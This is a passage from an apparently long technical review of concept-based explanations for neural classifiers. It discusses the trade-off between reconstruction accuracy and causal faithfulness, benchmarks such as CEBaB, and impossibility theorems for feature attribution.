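FACE's average divergence for ResNet-34 on ImageNet is 0.220, so the inequality guarantees only that the average distance is at most about 0.33, which is a weak limit on a scale from 0 to 1. On CelebA, where the divergence is 0.021, the limit is a more useful 0.10. The paper also argues that the added term makes the output respond predictably to changes in the concept scores. The inequality doesn't support that, because it compares the original state only with the complete reconstruction and doesn't limit how the output changes when a concept is removed.

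The best weight for the added term varies widely between datasets. On ImageNet and COCO, another image dataset, a weight of 10⁻⁵ improved the results for deleting and inserting concepts, while weights above about 10³ made them much worse. On CelebA, the results kept improving up to about 10⁵. Bhusal and colleagues suggest that matching the whole distribution is easier with CelebA's four classes than with hundreds. They then used 10⁻⁵ for the first two datasets and 10⁵ for CelebA, partly because these weights gave high deletion and insertion scores. They also use those scores to compare FACE with other methods, so its lead may be somewhat overstated.

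The deletion test is cumulative, so it does not measure the effect of each FACE concept separately. Bhusal and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested how the added term affects people's understanding of the concepts.

### Concepts that switch off when a text is reworded

A conditional effect counts only the inputs on which a concept is active, so it is less useful if the concept is active for accidental reasons. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured how often the features of a TopK autoencoder stayed active when a text was paraphrased. In GPT-2, raising K from 32 to 128 improved reconstruction but lowered this rate from 64.5% to 49.7% for rare features (those active on 0.5–5% of inputs). The total number of features made little difference.

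This happens because TopK keeps only the features above a cut-off. A larger K puts more features close to the cut-off, where small changes in wording can push them out. In one test, the features nearest the cut-off dropped out 94% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those farthest above it.

Huang and colleagues added a training loss that keeps a text's active features ranked above their closest competitors when the text is paraphrased. On held-out texts, the share of rare features that stayed active rose from 46.7% to 55.5%, with hardly any loss of reconstruction quality. The share rose by only 1.7 points on a Qwen model and fell by 0.8 points on Gemma-2-9B. They did not measure how removing features affects a classifier.

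ClassifSAE's K of 10 is much smaller, which should help, but its concepts are active on about 10% of texts, making them much less common than the features that almost always survived paraphrasing. Repeating its ablations on paraphrased articles would show whether the same concepts remain active and whether removing them still changes the classifier's decision.

### What each method gives up

| Method | Published removal test | Main gain | Main cost |
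|---|---|---|---|
| HI-Concept | Single concepts | Large effects with high recovery | Less coherent concepts than ConceptSHAP, longest training |
| ClassifSAE | Single concepts and groups | Coherent concepts, short training | Slightly lower recovery, small effects averaged over all texts |
| End-to-end autoencoder | None | Fewer active features for the same output | Longer training, features that vary with the seed |
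| End-to-end with later-layer penalty | None | Fewer active features, stable across seeds | Longer training |
| FACE | Cumulative deletion | Closer match to class probabilities | Larger squared error than ICE, coherence untested |
| Rank-stabilized autoencoder | None | Features that better survive rewording in GPT-2 | Little or no gain on two other models |

Lower recovery accuracy is seldom the main drawback of training concepts to have larger effects. HI-Concept loses almost no accuracy on AG News, and the more visible drawbacks are lower coherence and longer computing time. Coherence may decline partly because the causal loss favours broad concepts, and if so, that part of the decline could be avoidable. ClassifSAE's activation penalty improved coherence with or without the label classifier, and its formula is not specific to autoencoders. Adding the penalty to HI-Concept, and rewarding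 effects only on texts where a concept is active, would test whether a method can produce coherent concepts with large effects.

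## Whether a larger effect means a more faithful explanation

Comparisons of extractors by flip rate or average impact usually treat a higher figure as better. Zhao and colleagues reason that if a classifier uses a concept, removing it should change the prediction, so a concept whose removal changes nothing is probably just a correlate. They also define interpretability as how consistently a person can predict a model's results, and concepts without effects don't help predict what an edit would do.

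This reasoning separates concepts that have an effect from concepts that have none. Ranking methods by the size of their concepts' effects also assumes that larger effects make an explanation better. But a causally faithful explanation matches the real effects, some of which are small.

### Weak concepts and merged concepts

In *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned BERT to predict the star ratings of restaurant reviews. They measured how much the predicted rating rose when people rewrote a review so that one aspect of the meal went from bad to good. The rise was 1.90 stars for food, 1.42 for service, 1.27 for ambiance and 0.75 for noise. Human ratings rose by similar amounts, 1.84 stars for food and 0.72 for noise.

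BERT therefore relies on noise, but only weakly, so a faithful explanation should show a weak effect for it. The four effects average about 1.3 stars. Deleting noise from the explanation raises the average to about 1.5, although the explanation now omits something BERT uses.

Merging concepts also raises the mean flip rate. Suppose a film-review classifier computes the lead of "positive" over "negative" by adding three contributions: ±4 for acting, ±3 for plot and ±2 for music. Reviewers are equally likely to praise or criticise each one, independently of the others. Any two contributions outweigh the third, so the majority decides, and removing any one flips 25% of decisions. If a single concept, the total lead, replaces all three, it still recovers every decision, and removing it flips 50%. The mean flip rate has doubled, but the explanation is now circular, because the sign of the total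 lead is the decision.

HI-Concept seems to move in this direction. Its effects were largest when it used about as many concepts as there were classes, and Zhao and colleagues found that most of its concepts near BERT's output correspond to one class each. But the concepts contain more than the class label. One concept's top words are about stocks, oil and the dollar, and another's are about American sports leagues. Large effects can also occur without merging, since average impact was higher in BERT's earlier layers, where concepts mix several classes.

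In the extreme case, the concept is the class label itself. Goyal and colleagues use this case to check their method, because the label should have nearly the largest effect possible. For a classifier of coloured handwritten digits, they measured an effect of 0.152 out of a maximum of 0.2. Colour, which might actually tell a user something about the classifier, had an effect between 0.058 and 0.094.

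### Effects that exist only in the surrogate

HI-Concept never changes the classifier's weights, so its causal loss cannot change what BERT relies on. The loss more than triples the average accuracy change on AG News. The new concepts may more closely match what BERT already uses, or the surrogate may overestimate their effect. The accuracy change comes from the surrogate, so it can't show which explanation is correct.

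A surrogate can exaggerate a concept's effect without losing reconstruction accuracy. Suppose two concept scores both always equal the classifier's true lead. If a decoder adds half of each score, removing one score halves the lead and flips no decisions. Another decoder could multiply the first score by 10 and the second by −9. The sum is still the true lead, so reconstruction is perfect, but removing the first score leaves −9 times the lead, which flips every decision.

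Erasing all the information in both scores would flip only half the decisions of a classifier with two equally common classes. Ablating one concept in the second decoder flips 100% of them because it makes two scores differ that are always equal on real inputs. As in the earlier two-number example, reconstruction accuracy doesn't distinguish the decoders.

HI-Concept's causal loss would reward the second decoder, and its reconstruction terms would not penalise it. Such an extreme case is unlikely because the regularizer pushes concepts apart and the decoder's weights are frozen before the causal loss is introduced. Milder versions are possible, and can be detected by comparing each concept's effect in the surrogate with its effect in the classifier.

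### The case for large effects

Still, concepts that do nothing are a real problem, like the "weather" concept in the film-review example.

One of Zhao and colleagues' examples is a report on an Olympic basketball game between Spain and the American "dream team". Its label is World, but BERT classified it as Sports. ConceptSHAP's top concept highlights "leads", "as expected" and "on thursday", which don't explain the mistake. HI-Concept's top concept highlights "dream team", "game" and the names of countries, which help much more to explain why BERT might have predicted Sports.

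Their 2023 preprint also includes a human study, separate from the later one in which students predicted BERT's labels. Four PhD students in AI-related fields read 100 AG News articles with BERT's predicted label, apparently with two students per article. For each article they picked up to three words that they thought had most caused the label. Zhao and colleagues then calculated an "impact score" for every chosen word:

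impact score of a word = Σ (concept's score on the article) × (word's importance to that concept)

The sum covers the three concepts most similar to the article. The words the students chose averaged 0.83 under HI-Concept and 0.41 under ConceptSHAP. In an article about Google's share price, the students chose "devalued", "shares", "price" and "google", and HI-Concept highlighted all four.

The impact score measures whether an explanation highlights the words that people expect to matter, which researchers call plausibility. Despite its name, the score does not involve removing a word or a concept. *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (2026) credits Jacovi and Goldberg with formalising the difference between plausibility and faithfulness. A faithful explanation can be very implausible. For example, few people would pick the news agency's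 tag that Le Bail and colleagues blamed for Pythia-1B's mistake, so an explanation that found it would get a low score in this study.

The comparison also lacks a control, because Zhao and colleagues report no scores for the words that nobody chose. HI-Concept may therefore give higher scores to all words. Agreement between the students was moderate (a kappa of 0.41, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), and the study covers only one classifier and one training run of each method. It provides modest evidence that HI-Concept's explanations look more sensible than ConceptSHAP's, but hardly any that explanations with larger effects are more faithful. Zhao and colleagues advise using HI-Concept as an aid and not as ground truth.

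### Comparing the predicted effect with the real one

An alternative is to use the explanation to predict the effect of changing a concept, then make the change and measure the prediction error. An explanation that correctly predicts a weak effect then scores well, while one that exaggerates the effect scores poorly.

The real effect can be the Causal Concept Effect defined earlier, which is measured by setting a concept while keeping the rest of the input fixed. Goyal and colleagues tested several ways of estimating it on their pictures of horizontal and vertical bars, where they knew the true effect of colour because they could recolour each bar. They trained classifiers on data with different degrees of bias. One estimate simply compares average outputs for red and green bars, without intervening on colour. Another uses a variational autoencoder, a network trained to generate images, to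 make pairs of bars that differ only in colour.

| Share of red bars (horizontal / vertical) | True effect | Generated pairs | Plain comparison | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| 99% / 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| 98% / 2% | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In every row, the plain comparison gives the larger effect, but that effect is wrong. TCAV scores are on a different scale, so their size isn't comparable, but TCAV gives colour a score of 0.76 where colour has no effect.

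The results were similar when Goyal and colleagues pasted objects into photographs of bathrooms and showers. When the object appeared in 60% of bathrooms and 40% of showers, its true effect was 0.13. The generated pairs gave an estimate of 0.15, and the plain comparison gave 0.23.

Generated images have their own weakness, because the generator learns from the same biased data. If cars and bicycles usually appear together in that data, asking for a bicycle may also produce a car. Results also depend on how the experimenter uses the generator. When Goyal and colleagues started from real pictures of bars and generated only the recoloured version, the estimate in the second row of the table fell from 0.44 to 0.04.

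### Restaurant reviews edited by people

*CEBaB* uses human editors instead of a generator. Abraham and colleagues started with 2,299 OpenTable restaurant reviews. Crowdworkers edited what the reviews conveyed about food, service, ambiance or noise and kept everything else the same, bringing the total to 15,089 texts. Five people then checked what each text conveyed about these aspects, and five rated it from one to five stars. In 99% of cases, the majority agreed that the edit had achieved its goal.

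For each pair of texts, the real effect is the change in the classifier's five class probabilities. An explanation method is given only the first text and must predict that change. Its error is the average distance between the predicted and real changes. Abraham and colleagues measure this distance overall, by direction alone and by size alone. The table gives the errors for BERT, and lower is better.

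| Method | Overall error | Direction error | Size error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptSHAP | 1.25 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| Random guess | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| TCAV | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Similar real review | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| Repeated probing (INLP) | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| S-Learner | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 |

The simple baseline, "similar real review", finds another review with the desired combination of aspects and uses the classifier's output on that review as the prediction. S-Learner, a surrogate built from named concepts, predicts the four aspects from the text, maps them to the classifier's output with a linear model, and then changes one aspect. Most of the published methods did no better than the baseline.

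ConceptSHAP shows why the size of an effect isn't enough to judge whether an explanation is faithful. It estimates size better than a random guess, but its overall error is worse because its predicted changes tend to be in the wrong direction. This is partly due to the test, for which Abraham and colleagues had to adapt ConceptSHAP to four given concepts. Their version doesn't use information about whether an aspect is improving or getting worse, while S-Learner and the baseline do.

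TCAV's figures are what one would expect from a method that predicts almost no change, which suggests that a typical real change has a size of about 0.8. If so, S-Learner's 0.74 is only slightly better than predicting that no edit has any effect.

Before this test could be applied to HI-Concept or ClassifSAE, someone would have to work out what each concept means. Crowdworkers can rewrite a review to make the food sound worse, but they can't edit "concept 7" without knowing what it refers to. A wrong name would count against the explanation, as it should. The test also covers only one task, with short texts and four obvious concepts, and human edits are imprecise. When two people made the same edit to the same review, the ratings sometimes differed, though usually by no more than one star.

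### Training on the edits

Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, used such edits for training as well as testing. A causal proxy model is a copy of the classifier, trained to match the classifier's output on the original review. When it also receives an instruction such as "make the service bad", it is trained to match the classifier's output on the edited review, which it does not see.

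In one version, the instruction is a special token added to the text. In the other, each aspect has its own slice of the hidden state, and each slice is 192 numbers wide in BERT. To change the service to bad, the experimenter replaces the service slice with one from a review in which the service was bad. Since the model gets no other information about the change, training pushes everything relevant about service into that slice.

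For BERT, both versions reduced the overall error to 0.45, compared with 0.74 for the best earlier method. S-Learner improved only to 0.73 with the same edited reviews, so the gain doesn't come just from having more data. Human edits are expensive, so Wu and colleagues also tried pairing each review with a different real review that had the desired aspects. The token version's error was then 0.63, still lower than that of any earlier method.

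GPT-3, a large OpenAI language model, performed nearly as well as the hidden-state proxy without further training. It rewrote each review as instructed, and the classifier then processed the new text. When the classifier was a fine-tuned GPT-2, this method had an error of 0.43, compared with 0.41 for the proxy.

These proxies learn effects from the classifier's behaviour on edited inputs, whereas HI-Concept's causal loss favours any large effect, but to use the proxies, someone has to name the concepts in advance and label the data. By the rough estimate above, even an error of 0.45 is more than half the size of a typical change.

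Wu and colleagues also suggest deploying the proxy in place of the classifier. The GPT-2 proxy was at least as accurate as the original and predicted its own behaviour better than it predicted the original's, with an error of 0.36. Replacing the classifier may be a good engineering choice, but it changes which model is being explained.

### Getting the order right

Many users only need to know which concepts matter most. *LIBERTy* (2026), another benchmark for language models, therefore adds a measure called order-faithfulness. It builds on a condition from Gat and colleagues (2023) that an explanation should rank one concept above another if and only if the first has the larger true effect. The measure checks whether the explanation orders pairs of concept changes the same way as their true effects. Doubling every effect in the explanation would not change the score, but the score would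 fall if a causal loss made the explanation rank a weak concept above a strong one.

Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *TimeSAE*, prove a guarantee of this kind for a sparse autoencoder that explains models of time series, such as heart recordings or energy demand. The autoencoder reconstructs the input itself, and the original model then runs on the reconstruction. The theorem assumes that the model's output on the reconstruction is close to its output on the original series, and that after a concept is changed, the output is on average within some error ε of what a true intervention would have produced. If ε is small enough, a concept with a larger true effect than another also has a larger estimated effect.

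Each estimate can be off by ε in either direction, so the estimates are sure to preserve the order of two effects when the gap between them exceeds 2ε. Both estimates start from the same reconstruction, so any error in it cancels out when they are compared. In the restaurant example, the effect of food exceeds that of service by 0.48 stars, so errors below 0.24 would preserve their order. The effect of service exceeds that of ambiance by 0.15, which requires errors below 0.075. Oublal and colleagues describe the condition as errors smaller than the effects, but errors that small can still reverse the order of two large effects if they are close together.

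The theorem doesn't show that a trained autoencoder meets the condition. Checking the condition requires knowing the true outcome of each intervention, and anyone who knew those outcomes could measure the order directly.

In their experiments, Oublal and colleagues go back to the size of the effect. They remove the relevant concepts and count a larger change in output as greater faithfulness. One of these experiments allows a check on that choice, because it also scores how well each explanation picks out the time steps known to matter. Across eight versions of the training objective, the two scores give the same ranking except for one swap:

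| Training objective | Match with known time steps | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.741 | 2.12 |
| Without the consistency loss | 0.695 | 1.61 |
| Without the counterfactual loss | 0.638 | 1.91 |
| Autoencoder losses only | 0.521 | 1.21 |

This is better support for the premise than HI-Concept's human study, because larger effects mostly did go with better explanations. (The full method's figures are identical to those the paper gives for a different dataset, so one of the two labels may be wrong.) But none of the eight objectives directly rewards large effects, whereas HI-Concept's does, and a measure that works as an independent check can stop working once a method trains on it.

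### Effects of concepts that should be inactive

Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, ask where the effect comes from rather than how large it is. They train a new concept layer and output layer on top of a frozen network, then calculate what share of the total effect on the output comes from concepts labelled as present in the input. For example, the "dive" concept should contribute nothing when an aircraft is climbing.

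An earlier design of this type, CW-Net, identified the aircraft's manoeuvres with 91% and 98% accuracy on two pairs of opposite concepts, but the concepts that were present carried only 50.0% of the effect. Two of the four concepts are present at any time, so one would expect the same share if the effect were spread at random. In Rountree and colleagues' own design, CCW-Net, the present concepts carried 94.5% of the effect. Most of the improvement came from its architecture, which makes an absent concept contribute almost nothing. Even without the training losses that target causal effects, the share was 88.1%.

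They found the same problem in a concept bottleneck model that identifies bird species from 112 attributes. The model predicted the attributes with 97.7% accuracy, but 58.4% of the effect came from attributes labelled absent. Label errors can also reduce the share of the effect that comes from present concepts, with little change in concept accuracy. In a separate set of aircraft runs, mislabelling 10% of the data cut that share from 97.3% to 71.6%, while concept accuracy stayed at about 96%.

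The measure is a share, so inflating every effect by the same factor would not improve it. But it does not detect merged concepts. When Rountree and colleagues merged two of the aircraft concepts, the share stayed between 95.6% and 97.4%.

It also rests on the assumption that an absent concept should have no effect, which is sometimes wrong. A bird's lack of a crest can be a good reason to rule out a cardinal, and Canizales and colleagues found image classifications that depended partly on the absence of a concept. Finally, the effects occur inside the new layers, which were trained to do the task themselves. To explain an existing classifier post hoc, one would still have to show that it responds to the same concepts in the same way.

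## Whether the two goals must conflict

Zhao and colleagues call accurate reconstruction and large effects conflicting objectives. That could mean any of three things, and each needs different evidence.

- The two tests measure different things. One explanation that passes one test and fails the other is enough to establish this. ConceptSHAP, which combined near-perfect recovery with a flip rate of zero on film reviews with GPT-J, is an example.
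- Improving one result can worsen the other. Only an experiment that varies the weight training gives to each goal, and nothing else, can show this.
- No explanation can do well on both. This needs a proof, and a single counterexample refutes it.

The two goals don't always conflict. HI-Concept scored highly on both tests on AG News with DeBERTa, but the effects were measured in the surrogate, so they don't establish causal faithfulness. Treating each of the 768 coordinates of BERT's hidden state as a concept achieves both goals. The reconstruction is then the hidden state itself, so the surrogate is identical to the classifier and every removal has the same effect in both. Nobody could read such an explanation, so any unavoidable conflict must come from requiring the concepts to be few or readable.

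A limit on the number of concepts can also hurt both goals at once. The earlier film-review classifier adds ±4 for acting, ±3 for plot and ±2 for music. If the explanation may show only acting and plot, the surrogate follows acting alone, because acting always outweighs plot, and it recovers 75% of the classifier's decisions. Removing acting flips 50% of the surrogate's decisions but only 25% of the classifier's. Leaving out music therefore makes the explanation less complete and exaggerates the effect of acting.

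### Scores that add up to the output

The best-known impossibility theorems concern feature attribution, which scores each input feature (a pixel, a word, an applicant's income) for its contribution to one output. "Completeness" there usually means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output on this input and its output on a baseline, such as a black image. This constrains only the total, so a method could satisfy it by crediting the whole difference to the first feature and nothing to the others. For concepts, completeness means that they carry enough information to recover the classifier's decisions. Kelly and Chockler use the word differently, for a set of pixels that is both sufficient and necessary for a label.

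Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, proved that a saliency map, which has one score per feature, cannot in general satisfy both completeness and a property they call weak dependence. Their version of completeness is broader than the accounting rule, requiring only that the output, or its difference from the baseline, can be calculated from the scores and the input. Weak dependence applies to piecewise linear models, such as ReLU networks, which divide the input space into regions and are linear within each. It requires the scores to depend only on the region's weights and constant, not on where in the region the input lies. The gradient satisfies this because the slope is the same throughout a region.

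Two functions of a single feature illustrate the problem. Both equal 0 at x = 0 and rise with slope 1, which increases to 3 at x = 1 in one function and at x = 2 in the other. At x = 3 their outputs are 7 and 5. Both have gradient 3 there and gradient 1 at the baseline of 0, so these gradients don't determine the outputs. Past the bend, the functions are 3x − 2 and 3x − 4. A single score that depends only on the linear region could give the slope or the constant, but not both.

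With D features, the linear function in a region has D weights and one constant, but the saliency map has only D scores, so two different linear functions must share the same scores. Weak dependence keeps those scores fixed across the region, so no calculation from the scores and the input can give the correct output for both functions throughout it. This counting step relies on an unstated assumption that the scores change continuously with the weights. Without it, one could pack two numbers into one by alternating their digits. Srinivas and Fleuret note two exceptions, which are networks without constants and inputs in the same linear region as the baseline.

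Integrated Gradients is a popular method that satisfies completeness. It averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies each feature's average by that feature's change from the baseline. Srinivas and Fleuret apply it, with a baseline of (0, 0), to a function that equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both features are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1.

| Input | Output | Slopes at the input | Integrated Gradients |
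|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 6 | 3 and 1 | 2.5 and 3.5 |
| (2, 2) | 8 | 3 and 1 | 4 and 4 |
| (4, 4) | 16 | 3 and 1 | 10 and 6 |

The output is three times as sensitive to the first feature as to the second at all three inputs, yet Integrated Gradients ranks the second feature higher at one input and ties the two at another. In this example, completeness keeps the method from ranking the features by sensitivity. The two properties are still compatible here. Both pieces have a constant of zero, so the slopes and the input together recover the output.

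Srinivas and Fleuret avoid the conflict by adding a score for every constant inside the network. In a ReLU network, the inputs multiplied by their gradients, plus the constants multiplied by theirs, add up exactly to the output. This longer list of scores satisfies both properties, so the conflict comes from allowing only one score per feature. It returns when they condense the list into a single heat map.

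### Guessing how the model responds to a change

A theorem in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) bears more directly on what a removal would do. It covers every attribution method that is both linear and complete in the accounting sense. A method is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated Gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, which gives each feature its Shapley value.

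Suppose a user sees only the scores and has to say whether the output rises or falls when one feature increases slightly. Let p be the user's lowest probability of being right across all models whose output rises, and q the lowest across all models whose output falls. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

p + q ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives exactly 1. The same limit holds for groups of features and for deciding whether the output responds to the feature at all.

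The theorem has two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to take values outside the small range the user is asking about, and the baseline must include some of those values. When the baseline is the training data, one example outside the range is enough. Second, the set of possible models must contain functions that behave in any chosen way inside the range and are piecewise linear outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

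The proof relies on the distance between the input and the baseline. Suppose a model has one feature, the input is 0, the baseline is 3, and the question is how the model behaves between −1 and 1. Completeness requires the score to equal f(0) − f(3). A model with f(x) = x in this range and a model with f(x) = −x both get a score of 0 if they return to 0 at x = 3, as does a model that is flat everywhere. Changing any of these models near the baseline can give it any score without altering its behaviour near the input. Linearity then extends the argument to models with many features.

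This is a worst case that may be rare in real networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments on five tabular datasets, including credit approval and the origin of wines, and three image datasets. They trained ten networks per dataset and used 20 test examples. To find the right answers, they changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and reran the network. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test, both at predicting which direction of change would raise the output and at identifying features to which the output was sensitive. Simpler local methods, such as the plain gradient, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

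Their remedy is to run altered inputs through the model and observe the output. They calculate that, if the output can't change faster than the features do, about 20,000 evaluations are enough to check ten features together, with no false alarms and over 90% of real sensitivities detected.

### What carries over to concepts

The theorem applies to concepts if we treat the concept scores as the features and the surrogate as the model. An auditor who found a SHAP value of zero for the gender concept in a recruitment decision could not conclude that changing that concept would leave the decision unchanged.

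However, the theorem doesn't apply when everything after the concept scores is linear, because the set of possible models is too simple. With a baseline of zero, each concept's attribution equals the contribution lost when that concept is removed, so the attributions predict the effect of every removal correctly. Text-classifier studies measured some of their smallest effects just before the output, where the remaining computation is linear or close to it, so the theorem is unlikely to explain those effects.

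The theorem also does not cover ablation, because ablation runs the surrogate on an altered state instead of inferring the result from a score. In this respect, it resembles the remedy Bilodeau and colleagues recommend.

The proof uses the idea that two models can agree in one region and behave quite differently elsewhere. This applies here too, since a surrogate with perfect recovery can respond to a removal differently from the classifier. But the proof does not rule out an explanation that has both high recovery and causal faithfulness.

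Srinivas and Fleuret argue that their saliency map fails because it has too few numbers. A short list of concepts may fail for a similar reason, though the parallel is loose. One could add to the list the part of the hidden state that the concepts miss. Kumar and Ahuja point out that three extractors, including ICE, meet a completeness criterion this way, but the leftover part has no interpretation to show a reader.

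There is also a theorem that points the other way. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) calls a set of features sufficient if keeping only those features roughly preserves the output, and necessary if removing them takes the output roughly to its baseline value. The paper searches for sets that minimise

α × (error in sufficiency) + (1 − α) × (error in necessity)

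The union of a sufficient set of τ₁ features and a necessary set of τ₂ features is both sufficient and necessary. The theorem's conditions guarantee that the two sets overlap, so their union has fewer than τ₁ + τ₂ features. An explanation can therefore meet both requirements, though it may have to be longer.

The guarantee assumes that a sufficient or necessary set remains so when features are added, but image classifiers can violate this assumption. The guarantee also covers only the removal of the whole set, so a set of redundant concepts can satisfy it.

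### Three tests with three winners

In feature attribution, different tests of faithfulness can even rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, demonstrate this with three common measures:

- Infidelity is the average squared difference between the change in output that the scores predict and the change that actually occurs when the input is altered. Lower is better.
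- Sufficiency is the drop in output when only the selected features remain. Lower is better.
- Comprehensiveness is the drop in output when the selected features are removed. Higher is better.

Their example has four features and an output of 20. Removing each feature on its own lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Each of three explanations gives every feature a score, and the two features with the highest scores count as selected.

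| Scores | Selected features | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation wins on one measure. The top one predicts every single removal perfectly, yet comes last on the other two.

These reversals depend on features interacting. Removing feature 1 lowers the output by 12, but features 1 and 2 alone produce an output of only 1, while features 2 and 3 produce 7. If each feature contributed separately to the output, sufficiency and comprehensiveness would always rank sets of the same size the same way, because removing a set would subtract exactly the contribution that keeping it preserves. The two measures therefore give the same ranking for a class's logit when concepts feed into a linear output layer, although their rankings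 can still differ for probabilities or labels.

The three measures closely resemble tests of concepts. Sufficiency is like recovery accuracy, comprehensiveness is like removing a group of concepts, and infidelity is like causal faithfulness because both compare predicted effects with real ones.

### Whether the purpose should decide

Shanklin and colleagues think each of these measures can be correct, depending on the purpose of the explanation. In their view, an explanation is faithful if its claim about the model is accurate, but a list of scores or features doesn't specify that claim. Selecting a feature could mean that the output depends on it, or that the selected features are enough to produce the output. The purpose of the explanation has to determine which claim to test.

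When American lenders refuse credit, they must send the applicant a notice stating the principal reasons. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons by Shapley value. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only when they occur together. Past late payments add 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The short history and the heavy credit use each get a Shapley value of 2, so a notice with two reasons lists the late payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting either the short history or the heavy credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed reasons. If the applicant's credit use was misreported, the notice would not prompt them to check it.

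Ranking reasons by the effect of correcting each one alone has the opposite weakness. If two problems are redundant, meaning that either is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so neither gets any credit. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purpose of the notices supports comparing the applicant with someone close to the approval threshold but doesn't settle how to treat interactions.

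Kumar and Ahuja take nearly the opposite position. They define a completely faithful explanation as one from which a surrogate can reproduce the model's output on every input, and they reject deletion tests as unreliable. They want the field to adopt their measure, SURF, as the standard. One good reason for a standard is that developers of new extractors have tended to introduce a new measure with each method, which makes results hard to compare and lets developers pick a flattering test. Choosing the measure according to purpose could leave them the same freedom, unless they have to state and defend their choice in advance.

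But users of SURF still have to decide which error matters, because it reports one for logits and another for probabilities, and the two can disagree. In Kumar and Ahuja's own benchmark on an image classifier, CRAFT has a smaller logit error than ICE (3.19 against 3.33), while ICE has a much smaller probability error (0.628 against 0.878). SURF also can't replace a removal test for a user who wants to predict the result of an edit. Shanklin and colleagues have the better argument on this point, though a common standard for each purpose would still be valuable.

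### How to measure a trade-off

Whether better recovery costs causal faithfulness in practice is an empirical question. HI-Concept is a convenient method for testing it because its causal loss has a weight of its own. An experimenter could proceed as follows:

1. Train the explanation at about ten different weights, starting from zero. Keep the number of concepts and all other settings the same, and don't discard weak concepts afterwards, since that raises the average effect.
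2. For each run, plot recovery accuracy against how closely the effects in the surrogate match those in the classifier. Use the same texts and the same replacement value every time. The restaurant reviews that people edited one aspect at a time could supply real effects for four known concepts.
3. Compare runs whose concepts are about equally coherent. Otherwise a method could gain on both axes by producing concepts that nobody can interpret.
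4. Repeat every run with several random seeds.

Matching effects is much harder for concepts that nobody has named, and the experimenter may have to plot the size of the effects instead. Plotting size would test the conflict Zhao and colleagues describe, but not whether the explanation is causally faithful.

Seeds matter most when concepts are correlated. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that if retraining can reverse the importance of two correlated features, no ranking can order every feature, stay the same across retrained models and match each of them. Averaging over at least 25 models reduced reversals to below 1%, but it reported interchangeable features as tied. Their theorem concerns retrained models, but retraining an extractor could similarly reverse the order of two redundant concepts.

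If the two goals conflict, then beyond some level of causal faithfulness, no weight or seed would keep recovery as high as before. One run with poor recovery might only reflect poor training. Optimizing a weighted sum of the two goals can also miss parts of this limit on achieving both, so the experimenter should additionally fix a minimum recovery accuracy and seek the best causal effects above it. Recovery must have room to fall, so the test needs few concepts or an earlier layer. If doubling the number of concepts moved the limit outwards, the conflict would come from the length of the explanation.

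No published comparison in the text-classifier studies does all this. Zhao and colleagues come closest, but they compare only two settings, with and without the causal loss, on a single seed. Adding the loss greatly increased the effects and barely reduced recovery. Bhusal and colleagues and Yeh and colleagues also varied weights in their objectives, but none of those weights rewards the effect of removing a concept.

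Kumar and Ahuja plot SURF's errors against the number of concepts. ICE, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and an extractor based on singular value decomposition gained little from more concepts or got worse on at least one error. Sparse autoencoders improved at first and then fluctuated. Only two methods, which represent each concept by several directions instead of one, improved steadily before levelling off. These curves measure how much accuracy a shorter explanation loses, but not the effect of removing concepts.

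Le Bail and colleagues trained HI-Concept on BERT in 11 minutes, so the missing experiment, with ten weights and five seeds per weight, would take about nine hours on one graphics processor.
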